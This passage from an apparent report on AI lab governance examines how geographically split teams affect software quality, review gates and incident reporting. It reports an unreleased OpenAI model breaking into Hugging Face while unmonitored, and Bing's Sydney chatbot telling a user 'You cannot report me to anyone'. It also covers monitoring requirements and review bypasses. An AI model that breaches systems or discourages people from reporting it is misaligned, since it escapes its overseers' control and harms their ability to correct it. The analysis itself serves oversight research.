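Perhaps most surprisingly, no single executive in India was in charge of all the engineers there. Low-level teams spanned borders, and engineers in two countries often had the same direct manager, who could introduce them to each other and notice when they weren't coordinating.

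Bird and colleagues warn that they haven't shown that any of these practices caused the good result. They had no version of Vista written without the practices for comparison, and managers asked to explain a success will naturally mention things they are proud of. The researchers also say they have no reason to expect the same result from an outsourced project.

There is some separate evidence that reporting lines matter. Nagappan, Murphy and Basili, in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, used eight measures of who had worked on each Vista file to predict whether it would be prone to failure. These included the number of engineers, the number who had since left the company, how far down the hierarchy the file's effective owner sat, and how many separate parts of the organisation had made a substantial share of the changes. Of the files the model labelled failure-prone,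 86.2% were, and it identified 84.0% of all failure-prone files. The corresponding figures were 79.3% and 66.0% for a model based on the code's complexity, and 73.8% and 62.9% for one based on defects found before release.

From this, Bird and colleagues conclude that organisation matters much more than geography, and that a project would do better with one compact organisation in several countries than with several organisations in one place. They are probably right about Vista, but the evidence is less direct than it looks. The eight measures also include how often engineers edited the file, which depends as much on the code as on the organisation. Prediction also doesn't establish causation, since a troublesome file may attract engineers from all over the company to fix it.

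A lab has to decide whether its London evaluators report to the head of the London office or to the same evaluation manager as their colleagues in San Francisco. The Vista evidence favours the shared manager, at least for spotting poor coordination. That evidence doesn't show whether evaluators with a shared manager would find it easier or harder to object to a release.

### Defects and delay at other companies

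Motorola published figures for each site, which Microsoft didn't. In the early 2000s it built a trial version of a third-generation mobile phone system with teams in six countries. According to Battin, Crocker and colleagues (2001), in *Leveraging resources in global software development*, the division's headquarters in Illinois had only about 20% of the staff the project required. Bird and colleagues reproduce the results:

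| Site | Thousands of lines of code | Defects per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|
| Arlington Heights, US (first entry) | 54 | 0.8 |
| Arlington Heights, US (second entry) | 74 | 1.3 |
| Beijing | 57 | 0.7 |
| Tokyo | 56 | 0.2 |
| Bangalore | 165 | 0.5 |
| Singapore | 45 | 0.1 |
| Adelaide | 60 | 0.5 |

Every foreign site had a lower defect rate than either American entry. Weighted by the amount of code, the average rate was about 1.1 for the American entries and about 0.44 for the foreign sites. The Vista study lacks this comparison between home and foreign sites.

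But the sites built different parts of the system, and the Americans may have had the hardest ones. Singapore's rate of 0.1 defects per thousand lines is only four or five defects in 45,000 lines, which could reflect excellent engineers, simple code or light testing. Motorola's engineers credited the project's success mainly to using liaisons between sites, making each site responsible for a whole component throughout its life, and planning for time differences and distance.

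Splitting work between sites can also slow it down. Herbsleb and Mockus, in *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development*, studied changes to software at Lucent, a telecommunications company. In a department with sites in Britain, Germany and India, a change took about 5 days if everyone involved was at one site and 12.7 days if they weren't. In another department, split between the US and Ireland, the figures were about 7 and 18 days.

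The researchers then controlled for the size of the change, the number of people involved and several other factors, and found no separate effect of being spread across sites on how long the work took. Changes that crossed sites involved more people than similar changes at one site, and changes with more people took longer, which seems to account for most of the delay. Large or wide-ranging changes weren't especially likely to cross sites, so they don't explain the delay.

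This complicates the Vista result. If splitting the work brings in more people, then controlling for the number of developers removes part of the harm of splitting from the estimate. The fall from 9.2% to 4.6% may mean that large teams are the problem, or that distance causes trouble partly by making teams larger. A lab deciding whether to split a project should probably give more weight to the 9.2% figure, since adding a site will also add people.

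A survey of Lucent's staff may partly explain why more people become involved. Staff reported dealing with 16 colleagues a week at their own site and about 5 at other sites. They found distant colleagues harder to identify and reach, and felt less like part of the same team. They also believed that they helped overloaded colleagues equally at every site, but that distant colleagues were less willing to help them. Staff at different sites believed this about each other, so some of them were probably wrong. Such a belief would be a problem if the distant colleague were supposed to review your safety test.

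Ramasubbu and Balan (2007), in *Globally Distributed Software Development Project Performance*, looked at speed and defects together in 42 projects at one large software company. Each project divided its work between a centre in India and one in the US. If *a* and *b* are the percentages of the work done at each centre, their measure of dispersion is

100² − *a*² − *b*²

which is 0 when one centre does everything, 1,800 for a 90–10 split and 5,000 for an even split. A 1% rise in this index went with a fall of about 1% in productivity, measured as the amount of working software per hour.

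The study also estimated that dispersion lowered quality, measured by the defects customers found in trials before accepting the software. But the estimate was so imprecise that chance could easily account for it (p = .444). Bird and colleagues describe the study as showing lower quality in more dispersed projects, which overstates the result. Ramasubbu and Balan argue only that dispersion affected quality indirectly, because dispersed teams had to spend more time to reach the same quality.

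All 42 projects were split between sites, and the least dispersed was roughly a 90–10 split. The study therefore compares divided projects with more evenly divided ones, and can't show what a company loses by opening a second site. The company's experience is also closer to a best case than an average one, because it had very strict procedures and recruited the staff of both centres mainly from India, which removed most cultural differences.

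Reviews and testing were associated with higher productivity, and Ramasubbu and Balan calculated that a company investing more in them could reduce a 1% productivity loss due to dispersion to 0.1%. But their model doesn't test whether these activities help dispersed teams more than other teams. It treats them as useful to all teams, so the gain offsets the loss without necessarily fixing the problems that distance causes.

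### Why the plants and the software gave different answers

The two main studies can both be right because they made different comparisons. The drug study compared a foreign site with a home site, while the Vista study compared work shared between sites with work done at a single site. A company's foreign site could easily be weaker even if sharing work between the sites does no harm. Sharing might even help, if engineers from the stronger site catch the weaker site's mistakes.

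The studies also measured different things. FDA inspectors recorded whether staff followed procedures, while the Vista researchers counted failures in the finished product. A plant can break the rules for years and still make good drugs, because its process has a margin of safety or a later test catches the bad batches. A programmer can ignore the coding rules and have a colleague or an automated test find the error before release. Even if both industries had both problems, inspections would tend to reveal more of the trouble abroad than counts of product failures would.

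The nature of the work probably matters too. Engineers in Hyderabad and Redmond could change the same file, and a shared system built and tested the result wherever the change came from. In a drug plant, workers follow the daily discipline in one building, and people elsewhere see mostly the plant's records. Gray similarly said that this discipline is harder to monitor and ensure when a plant is offshore.

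Companies can carry good management across borders. In *Americans Do IT Better* (2012), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen found that American multinationals' establishments in Europe got more productivity from their computers than other multinationals' establishments did. Establishments also improved more in this respect after a takeover by an American multinational than after a takeover by another multinational. The economists traced most of the advantage to tougher practices in hiring, promoting, rewarding and dismissing people.

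Headquarters controls those levers directly, and productivity gains are easier to see than safety gains. If a company promotes people for launching on time, successfully extending its promotion system to foreign subsidiaries can also spread the wrong priorities.

Model work resembles both industries in part. Code that prepares training data or runs evaluations goes through shared systems, much like Vista's code, so a lab that uses the same tools everywhere has some reason to expect quality to fall only slightly when this work is spread across sites. Deciding whether an odd result deserves another day's investigation is more like running a drug plant. It depends on tacit knowledge and on discipline that colleagues elsewhere can't see, so a lab should expect more trouble when those decisions are made at several sites.

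### What defects and inspections can miss

Of the two measures, an inspection score better reflects a site's safety practices, because it records what staff did as well as how things turned out. If evaluators skipped a required test, that is a real failure even if the model was harmless, and an inspector can find it. But a site that has adopted a practice only ceremonially may still score well, particularly if it knows when the inspectors are coming. Technology Networks' *Generic Drugs Produced in India Linked to More Severe Adverse Events* raises this concern about the FDA's overseas inspections.

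Defect counts have a different weakness because they miss problems that nobody reports. Vista had a huge number of users, and their crashes exposed its defects whether or not the responsible engineer wanted anyone to know. A model's dangerous ability may not show up in ordinary use. It can go unnoticed for months until someone with bad intentions finds it, and that person has no reason to report it.

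Serious safety failures are also too rare to compare using the averages that work for software. Suppose headquarters mishandles 1 safety test in 100 and a foreign site mishandles 2. If each site runs 50 tests, the foreign site has more than a one-in-three chance of making no mistakes. The lab would need more than 2,000 tests at each site to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A doubled error rate could go unnoticed for years, and the lab might reasonably, but wrongly, describe the two sites as equally good.

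With incident reports, it is uncertain even which site is safer. A site that reports twice as many near misses may have had twice as many, or its staff may be more willing to report them. Motorola's table has the same problem to a lesser degree, since it counts only defects that somebody found and recorded.

Outsiders can't repeat the Puerto Rican comparison on AI labs, because labs don't publish which site trained or tested which part of a model. Ball (2025), one of the researchers on the generic drug study, told a US Senate committee that poor drug quality is nearly impossible to explain without knowing where the drug was made.

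A lab could run its own comparison between sites, with closer matching than Gray and his colleagues had. It could give evaluators in London and San Francisco the same saved copy of a model, with the same instructions and deadline, and not tell either team about the other. Any difference in the scores would come from the evaluators or from chance. The lab should also compare what each team wrote down without being asked, such as a broken test or a strange answer outside the scoring rules, because two teams can give the same score even if only one noticed a problem.

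## Review gates when the work and the reviewers are in different countries

A lab can tolerate one site being weaker than another if a review gate catches the weak work before it does harm. But a gate can stop only the work that reaches it, and work done at another site can miss review in more ways.

### The parts of a gate

A review gate needs a scope (the work it covers), an event that triggers the review, evidence for the reviewers, a decision-maker with the power to stop the work, and a record of what that person approved. Distance can damage each of these parts. The imaginary lab described earlier can serve as an example. It has headquarters in San Francisco, evaluators in London and a team in Singapore that fine-tunes existing models.

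When a review gate misses work it should cover, the cause tends to be an ambiguous word in the rule. Suppose the rule requires a review before the lab "releases a new model". The Singapore team fine-tunes an existing model on Malay customer-service conversations and lends it to one bank for a month. The team considers this a pilot of an old model, so it doesn't ask for a review. A team in San Francisco might have read the rule the same way, but it would be more likely to run into the person who wrote it and be corrected.

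Even when everyone agrees that the rule covers a piece of work, the review often starts only when a team member fills in a form, which people forget to do. Time zones can also cause mistakes. If Singapore plans to launch on Tuesday morning and headquarters in San Francisco has booked the review for Tuesday morning, the launch will come first, because it is still Monday in San Francisco when Singapore starts work on Tuesday.

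The evidence often comes from the site under review. A reviewer in the same building who doubts it can watch the test, but one in San Francisco gets slides, perhaps with sample answers in a language they can't read. The evidence can also be accurate but describe the wrong model. For example, a London team might test a model on Friday, and a Singapore team might then train it further over the weekend and launch the new version.

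Two people can each think the other is responsible for approving a launch. The head of the Singapore office may assume that an evaluation manager in San Francisco has approved it, while that manager assumes that the office head decides on local products. Naming a single decision-maker solves this, but then the work waits whenever that person is asleep or on holiday, and staff who have waited repeatedly will be tempted to treat silence as approval.

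A refusal by reviewers in San Francisco may have no effect if engineers in Singapore hold the software permissions and have promised the model to a customer. A strong foreign site is more likely to have the opposite problem. Evaluators in London, for example, may find a good reason to stop a launch but be unable to stop it until their colleagues in San Francisco start work.

The record matters most when an approval comes with conditions. Suppose headquarters uses a video call to approve the Malay model for 500 testers, and nobody writes down the limit. Six months later, a new manager in Singapore knows only that headquarters approved the model, and opens it to everybody.

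### What the labs' published rules cover

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish rules for their most important review gates. These rules cover the gravest risks, such as help with biological weapons, rather than every change a team might make.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires stronger safeguards for a model that reaches a "High" or "Critical" level of dangerous capability. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but was still applying it on 1 September, when it designated Astra as its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* because of the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws.

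The second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, applies parts of the same approach to meet laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) published it in May 2026 and said the older framework was still the foundation of its approach. The newer framework includes a useful commitment to record why OpenAI considers a model's risks acceptable and what could foreseeably make that reasoning wrong.

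Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the company's review gate. It took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Every three to six months, the company's experts write a Risk Report on its models, and colleagues look for weaknesses in the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for development and release. Because new models can come out between reports, the officer must also approve relevant decisions about individual models.

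Google DeepMind works under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The newest version Google DeepMind listed in July was 3.1, from April. Google tests a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before its first external release, and tests later versions if they are substantially more capable. An "appropriate governance function", which Google doesn't name, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

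The table compares what the three companies' texts cover. For OpenAI, the last three rows refer to the Frontier Governance Framework.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Use inside the company | "In some cases" | Models that pose significantly more risk than those in earlier reports | High-risk uses, such as automating AI research |
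| Subsidiaries and affiliates | Names one American and one Irish company | No mention | No mention |
| Foreign offices | No mention beyond the Irish company | No mention | No mention |

OpenAI Ireland Limited is the legal provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the EU, and its directors oversee the models' risks for EU purposes. One foreign unit therefore has a formal say over models that people elsewhere built. The evidence problem is reversed for its directors, who depend on what staff in San Francisco and London tell them. The document doesn't mention London, although model work takes place there.

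None of the companies exempts a foreign office, which makes these omissions less alarming. Their rules are about models, and a model that Anthropic trains in Zurich is still an Anthropic model. Google defines internal deployment as release only to Google employees. That would ordinarily include its staff in Singapore, though Google doesn't specify whether employees of every subsidiary count. The texts leave open who at a site must start a review, who may decide when it is night at headquarters, and whether a local version of a model needs its own review. The labs may have answered these questions in internal rules.

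Whether a review gate covers internal use matters more for a captive centre, because its staff work with models long before release. Google requires its governance function to accept the remaining risk of misuse before an external release, but not before internal use or further development. It considers background checks and access restrictions enough, for now, to deal with misuse by its own employees. For models that could speed up AI research or escape human control, the requirement also covers high-risk internal uses, but not further development. So a team in Singapore could keep training such a model without the governance function's approval, which Google would require only before an external release or a high-risk internal use.

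Anthropic's reports must cover any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If such a model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, the company must publish an analysis within 30 days of reaching that conclusion. This duty to disclose can't stop the model from being used. But Anthropic does appear to have a gate at this point, because the contents of its *Risk Report* (2026) include a "pre-internal-deployment review process". OpenAI has also moved towards covering earlier stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

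OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that they can stop work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that the company paused one kind of training for two weeks in 2026 while it strengthened its monitoring and security, and kept its largest planned run on hold. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Headquarters made both decisions, and each applied to the whole company, so they don't show whether an evaluator in London could hold up a single launch.

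Such pauses aren't always obligatory, either. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Since February 2026 it has separated what it will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it doesn't promise to follow the recommendations if others don't. It still commits to delay in some situations, for example when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and lacks a strong argument that the risk is contained. Staff at a site now need to know more about how headquarters sees the competition to tell whether a bad test result will stop a launch.

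### The Bing test in India

The best-known allegation that a company skipped a review gate during work abroad involves Microsoft and OpenAI, whose joint Deployment Safety Board was meant to review new models for major risks before public release. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI's governance division, told the New York Times that the board and other protocols rarely seemed to slow anything down.

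Kokotajlo's example, in the version the NZ Herald carried, was a new Bing search engine that Microsoft began quietly testing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet released. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft didn't get the board's approval first. According to this version, the board found out through a series of reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

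Microsoft disputed this at the time. Its spokesperson Frank Shaw said the Indian tests hadn't used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He also said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor to the safety board had reviewed and approved it. If so, the board may not have existed under that name in 2022, but this wouldn't explain the disagreement about which model Microsoft used.

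Later reporting supports Kokotajlo. In 2025 the journalist Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. According to Hagey, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, didn't mention this during a long board meeting, and the independent directors learned of it when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway afterward. Hagey and Kokotajlo may have relied on some of the same people, so the second account isn't entirely independent confirmation, but Kokotajlo is probably right that the approval was missing.

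At least one user had complained in public. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) describes a post by Deepa Gupta, a user in India, on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022. A Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had become rude after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta mentioned reporting it, the chatbot replied, "You cannot report me to anyone", and added that nobody would listen. Fortune, which published the article, couldn't confirm that the replies were authentic, but they closely resembled what American users saw three months later.

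The support representative who answered on the forum didn't seem to know what the chatbot was, and asked whether the post was about Bing. Semafor found another user there who thought Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. Yet after the American launch in February 2023, Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of web services, wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that the team had apparently missed some cases.

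Gupta's complaint doesn't show which model was running. Microsoft said in February 2023 that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature "based on earlier models", which it had begun testing in India in late 2020. Gupta could have been talking to one of those earlier models, GPT-4, or some combination.

If Kokotajlo and Hagey are right, the trigger failed first, because nobody brought the test to the board beforehand. The board then either could not stop the test or chose not to. A scope problem may explain both, since Microsoft's managers could have considered a limited test in one market less than a release. Google's current framework leaves some room for that view. It allows small, private releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, without the full capability assessment, although the governance function must still accept the risk.

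The case is weaker evidence about a lab's own foreign offices. Microsoft was OpenAI's partner, testing a product on the public, not doing model work at a captive centre. Nothing in these accounts suggests that staff in India decided to skip the board. The relevant boundary for the approval was between two companies. Anthropic's policy now addresses this sort of gap by requiring the Responsible Scaling Officer to review major contracts, including deployment partnerships.

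Distance probably did more to keep the evidence from getting through. Gupta wrote the complaint in English on Microsoft's own website more than two months before the launch, but it doesn't seem to have reached Parakhin's team.

### Bypasses without a border

Review gates also fail when everyone is in the same country. On 14 May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. Its developer, xAI, soon said publicly that somebody had changed Grok's standing instructions without authorisation, at about 3.15 a.m. California time, to make it give a particular response on a political topic. xAI already had a review process for such changes, which it said the person had bypassed. It promised to add checks to stop employees changing the instructions without review, to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock,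 and to publish the instructions.

That account involves no foreign office or outside partner. The change was subject to xAI's review process, but the process could not stop an employee with the right permissions, wherever that employee worked.

OpenAI had a different failure in 2026, when an unreleased model it was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Any trigger that depends on an estimate of danger has this weakness, because an estimate that is too low prevents the check that might have corrected it.

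OpenAI has since required a new kind of monitoring for reinforcement learning on all models at least as capable as a model called Sol. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and it uses about 20% more computing power. This could be a problem at a foreign site with a fixed computing budget, because staff there would have a reason to judge their model slightly less capable than Sol and therefore exempt.

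Most lapses are more routine than these. When Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under its policy, it found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. It also found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

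Reorganisation at headquarters can also weaken a review gate. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Disbanding such a team would leave evaluators abroad unsure who should receive their results.

These cases suggest that before blaming a foreign site for a bypass, it makes sense to check whether someone at headquarters could have done the same thing. If so, moving the work to the home country wouldn't fix the weakness. The cases don't show that distance is harmless.

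### Why 99% is not enough

A gate can fail even if every team nearly always uses it. Suppose a lab makes 100 changes a year that its rules cover, and each has a 99% chance of reaching the gate, independently of the others. The chance that all of them reach it is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The chance that at least one misses is therefore

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If each change has a 99.99% chance of reaching the gate, the result falls to 1%. But that allows only one miss in 10,000 changes, which is hard to achieve when the process relies on people filling in forms. This is a strong reason to have software block any change that lacks an approval.

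If 20 of the 100 changes come from a weaker site, a foreign office where each change has a 95% chance of reaching the gate, and each of the other 80 still has a 99% chance, the probability that at least one change misses the gate rises from 63% to 84%.

All this assumes that one missed review doesn't make another more likely. That is reasonable if the cause is forgetfulness, but wrong if a site's staff have misread the rule, because they will keep misreading it. For example, a Singapore team that believes a pilot isn't a release will skip the review for every pilot.

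In a different scenario, the 100 changes come from four sites, with 25 each. Each site has a 1% chance of having misread the rule, in which case all 25 of its changes miss the gate. Otherwise they all reach it. Any single change still has a 99% chance of reaching the gate, and the lab should still expect one miss a year on average. But the chance of any miss in a year is now only about 4%, since 1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.04, and a year with any misses would have at least 25.

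A run of perfect years could easily mislead headquarters. If a team misreads the rule and never submits its pilots for review, its record looks the same from San Francisco as that of a team that runs no pilots. The misreading may also last a long time, because the team has no other pilot submissions to remind it, as someone who forgets a single form would. If the rule is badly worded, several sites may misread it in the same way.

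When many changes skip the gate, the problem is at least easier to detect than when only one does. If 25 of the 100 changes skipped it, a random sample of ten has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, compared with 10% if only one change skipped it. But the sample has to come from a list of every change the sites made, since the gate's records omit the changes that skipped it. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development as its models approach the ability to automate AI research, and those logs could supply the list.

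## How an incident report travels from a foreign site to headquarters

When work slips past a review gate, headquarters usually depends on someone at the site to report it. That person has to notice the problem, judge it worth reporting, dare to report it and find the right channel. People at headquarters then have to understand the report, prioritize it correctly, act on it and reply.

On a Friday afternoon, an engineer on the imaginary Singapore team notices that the classifier guarding the Malay customer-service model hasn't blocked any requests since Wednesday. A colleague had raised the blocking threshold for a demonstration and forgotten to lower it. The engineer resets it, and as far as anyone can tell, no customers were harmed.

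The engineer noticed because two quiet days were unusual for this customer. Staff in San Francisco might have taken the same silence for good behaviour, especially if none of them could read the conversations. A foreign site can therefore be the best place to notice trouble, if its staff know what is normal.

Next, the engineer has to decide whether this counts as an incident. The setting is back to normal, and the examples in the rule may all come from American products. An engineer at headquarters could ask the rule's author, but a question sent from Singapore at 5 p.m. on Friday arrives in the middle of the night in San Francisco. If nobody there answers it during their own Friday, the engineer won't have a reply until Tuesday, when the matter may hardly seem worth raising.

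Reporting it would also embarrass the colleague at the next desk. The site's manager hopes headquarters will send more model work to Singapore, and so would prefer a clean record. If staff have heard that the office might close, everyone there has a reason to want a clean record.

### Experiments on bad news

People pass on good news much faster than bad news. Researchers call the reluctance to pass on bad news the mum effect, and they have often studied it in software projects, where faults are harder to see in an unfinished product than in an unfinished building. Carrier Management (2014) summarised 14 studies of project reporting and said that many employees put a positive spin on what they tell senior managers, mainly because the employees have less power. This is worse in organisations that are unreceptive to bad news.

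Tan, Smith and colleagues (2003), in *Reporting bad news about software projects*, ran matching experiments in the United States and Singapore, chosen because American culture is relatively individualist and Singapore's relatively collectivist. Participants played the manager of a troubled project. The researchers varied the organisational climate (whether a report was likely to bring reward or punishment) and whether the manager could hope to keep the problem hidden.

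Climate had more influence on the Americans' decisions, while the chance of hiding the problem had more influence on the Singaporeans'. This suggests that rewarding honest reports would achieve more in San Francisco and making problems hard to hide would achieve more in Singapore, though it doesn't mean that Singaporeans keep quiet more than Americans do. A lab can take both measures at every site, so it doesn't need to know exactly how much the countries differ.

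Sajeev and Crnković's *Will They Report It?* summarises a similar role-play that Keil, Im and Mähring (2007) ran in the United States and South Korea. The role-play tested whether being able to save face by blaming someone else changes people's willingness to report. It had a statistically significant effect on Americans, but not on Koreans. When participants couldn't shift blame, the two groups didn't differ significantly. This would surprise anyone who expected saving face to matter mainly in Asia, but an effect that is significant in only one country doesn't prove that the countries differ, because the two effects could still be close in size.

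*Overcoming the mum effect in IT project reporting* describes another experiment on blame, which also tested time pressure. People were more willing to report bad news if they could blame an outside vendor or if the matter was urgent. Neither is usually true of a near miss at a captive centre, because the person at fault is a colleague and the danger has passed.

Sajeev and Crnković gave one of the earlier scenarios to 37 postgraduate students, most with work experience, on a course run jointly from Sweden and Croatia. In the scenario, nobody else knew about the problem and the project leader was about to leave for a better job, so honesty carried little personal risk. On a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 7 ("definitely not"), the students averaged 2 on whether they would tell their supervisor and 3.93, almost exactly "undecided", on whether they would tell someone more senior if the supervisor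 did nothing.

That second answer should worry a lab more. At a captive centre, the supervisor may be a local manager whose own boss is in another country, so going above the supervisor, which the students hesitated to do, is how the news would reach headquarters. A lab could avoid some of this hesitation by letting staff send reports directly to headquarters, without treating it as going over their manager's head.

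The students' answers didn't differ significantly between Western Europe, Eastern Europe and Asia, but the study was too small to rule out a difference. The published statistics imply that region accounted for about 16% of the variation in willingness to tell a supervisor (p = .06) and 8% of the variation in willingness to go higher. Those would be substantial effects if a larger study confirmed them.

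Ramingwong and Sajeev (2007), in *Offshore Outsourcing*, took a gloomier view of the risk of silence in projects that companies send abroad. According to the blog post *information hiding* (2007), they combined national culture scores with earlier work on fear of punishment and concluded that silence was more likely in Asia than in the West. They also wondered why nobody had found spectacular offshore failures caused by it. Silence may have hidden them, or national scores may be a poor guide to what happens in a particular office.

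A later study by Sajeev and Ramingwong (2010), *Mum Effect as an Offshore Outsourcing Risk*, supports the second answer. It compared Thai IT professionals with Thai students, 77 people in all. The two groups shared a national culture, but only the professionals had worked in the industry. The professionals scored lower on fear of consequences, communication gaps and power distance, which is inequality based on seniority and status. If the groups were about equal in size, these differences were large, at roughly 0.7 to 0.85 standard deviations. The workplace apparently encouraged silence less than the surrounding culture did, though people who are afraid to speak may also be less likely to enter or stay in the industry.

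Among the professionals, power distance had a correlation of 0.7 with team solidarity. Sajeev and Ramingwong suggest that people who feel far below their supervisors protect one another. In the Singapore example, the engineer may be keeping quiet out of loyalty to the colleague. If so, a promise of no punishment would have to cover the colleague as well as the engineer.

Thai students also gave loyalty as a reason for silence in *A tale behind Mum Effect* (Ramingwong and Ramingwong, 2013). Asked why they sometimes kept silent, 38 final-year computer engineering students gave 55 answers. Fifteen concerned team solidarity, including keeping good relationships and avoiding conflict. Fourteen concerned fear or uncertainty, of which six were about fear of consequences and eight came from students who were unsure of their own ideas. The students were describing silence in general, so the numbers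 don't transfer to an AI lab, but doubt probably keeps many engineers quiet as well.

On this evidence, climate, which managers can change, matters more than country. Country changed which pressures influenced people, but none of the experiments clearly showed that one nationality was less willing to report. This conclusion is tentative because the experiments covered few countries and mostly asked people what they would do in an imaginary project.

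A site's country can also affect whether its staff think speaking up is worthwhile and safe. *Organizational silence and whistle-blowing on IT projects* reports a role-playing experiment in which company structures, managers' behaviour, and demographic differences between employees and top managers all contributed to the belief that speaking up is useless or dangerous. A foreign site whose senior managers are all in California has many of those demographic differences from the day it opens.

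Projects within a single country can also fail because people don't report problems. CONFIRM, an American travel reservation system of the early 1990s, lost its backers $125 million by one account and $165 million by another. Managers covered up serious technical problems, and Sajeev and Crnković say auditors who discovered the problems kept quiet for fear of losing their jobs.

### From the channel to an answer

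Once the engineer is willing to report the classifier, they need to know where to report it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their companies' whistleblowing policies. New staff at a recently opened foreign office probably know the channels least well, because they have fewer experienced colleagues to ask.

If the engineer finds the right form, it will probably be in English. One of the Thai students cited having to use English as a reason for staying silent. Others may write less than they know. "Classifier threshold incorrect, now fixed" is accurate and easy to write in a second language, but it omits that the model ran without effective protection for two days. A reviewer in San Francisco could reasonably mark that as a minor configuration error. It would help if the form had fields for how long the fault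 lasted and who could use the model, and if people could write in their own language and have a colleague translate.

The reader's opinion of the sender matters too. Researchers call a failure to listen to bad news the deaf effect. *The role of a bad news reporter in information technology project escalation* describes a laboratory experiment in which people tended to ignore bad news if reporting it wasn't part of the sender's job, or if the sender didn't seem credible. An applied engineer in Singapore whom nobody at headquarters has met could be ignored for both reasons, as could a user like the one who complained about Bing's chatbot in India on a support forum. A lab can give every site a named incident lead with a formal duty to report, but it should still accept reports from everyone else, because the lead could also stop bad news from reaching headquarters.

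Even a correctly prioritized report can be delayed if the person handling it in San Francisco needs an answer from Singapore and each exchange takes a day. Some incidents must also be reported to a regulator by a legal deadline. The delay is less dangerous if someone at the site has the authority to contain the problem by withdrawing the model or tightening the filter.

The engineer needs a reply as well, even if headquarters decides to do nothing. Someone who hears nothing for three weeks can't tell whether headquarters fixed the problem, dismissed it or never saw it, and will probably put less effort into the next report. Replying takes little time, but headquarters has to remember to do it after the urgent work is over, when the engineer is more than eight thousand miles away.

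### Where reports get lost

The losses add up quickly. The following figures are invented. Suppose staff notice 80% of incidents and report 60% of those. Headquarters gives the right priority to 70% of the reports and acts on 90% of the ones it has prioritised correctly. The share of incidents that lead to action is

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.30

Of 100 incidents, staff notice 80 and report 48. About 34 of those get the right priority, and headquarters acts on 30. Although each step succeeds more often than not, headquarters doesn't act on 70 of the 100 incidents.

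| Step | Success rate now | Share leading to action if this step gains 10 points | Share leading to action if this step becomes perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 80% | 34.0% | 37.8% |
| Reporting | 60% | 35.3% | 50.4% |
| Right priority | 70% | 34.6% | 43.2% |
| Action | 90% | 33.6% | 33.6% |

Improving reporting produces the largest gain in both columns because reporting is the weakest step. Raising it by ten points produces a sixth more reports, while raising the last step by ten points produces only a ninth more action. Even perfect follow-up at headquarters would lead to action on only three or four more incidents in 100. But the gains from the ten-point improvements are close enough that the time and effort each requires could decide between them. If a better form raises the share of reports given the correct priority by ten points in a month, it may be a better first move than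 a change in workplace climate that takes years.

The steps also affect one another. Suppose a campaign raises the share of incidents reported from 60% to 90%, but the extra reports reduce the share given the correct priority from 70% to 50%. Only 32% of incidents then lead to action, so nearly all the benefit of the campaign is lost, and the people it persuaded to report learn that speaking up achieves little. Headquarters should therefore hire people to read the reports before it encourages more reporting.

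An average reporting rate can also hide which incidents are reported least. If staff report 60% of all incidents but only 30% of those that make their own team look bad, about 15% of the embarrassing ones lead to action. A lab might then receive many reports about broken dashboards and almost none about skipped tests.

### What a low count means

Headquarters can't do this calculation with real figures, because it sees the 48 reports but doesn't know about the other 52 incidents. A site that sends five reports a year may have had six incidents or 60. Managers who compare sites by report counts, especially those who reward low counts, will encourage sites to leave most incidents unreported.

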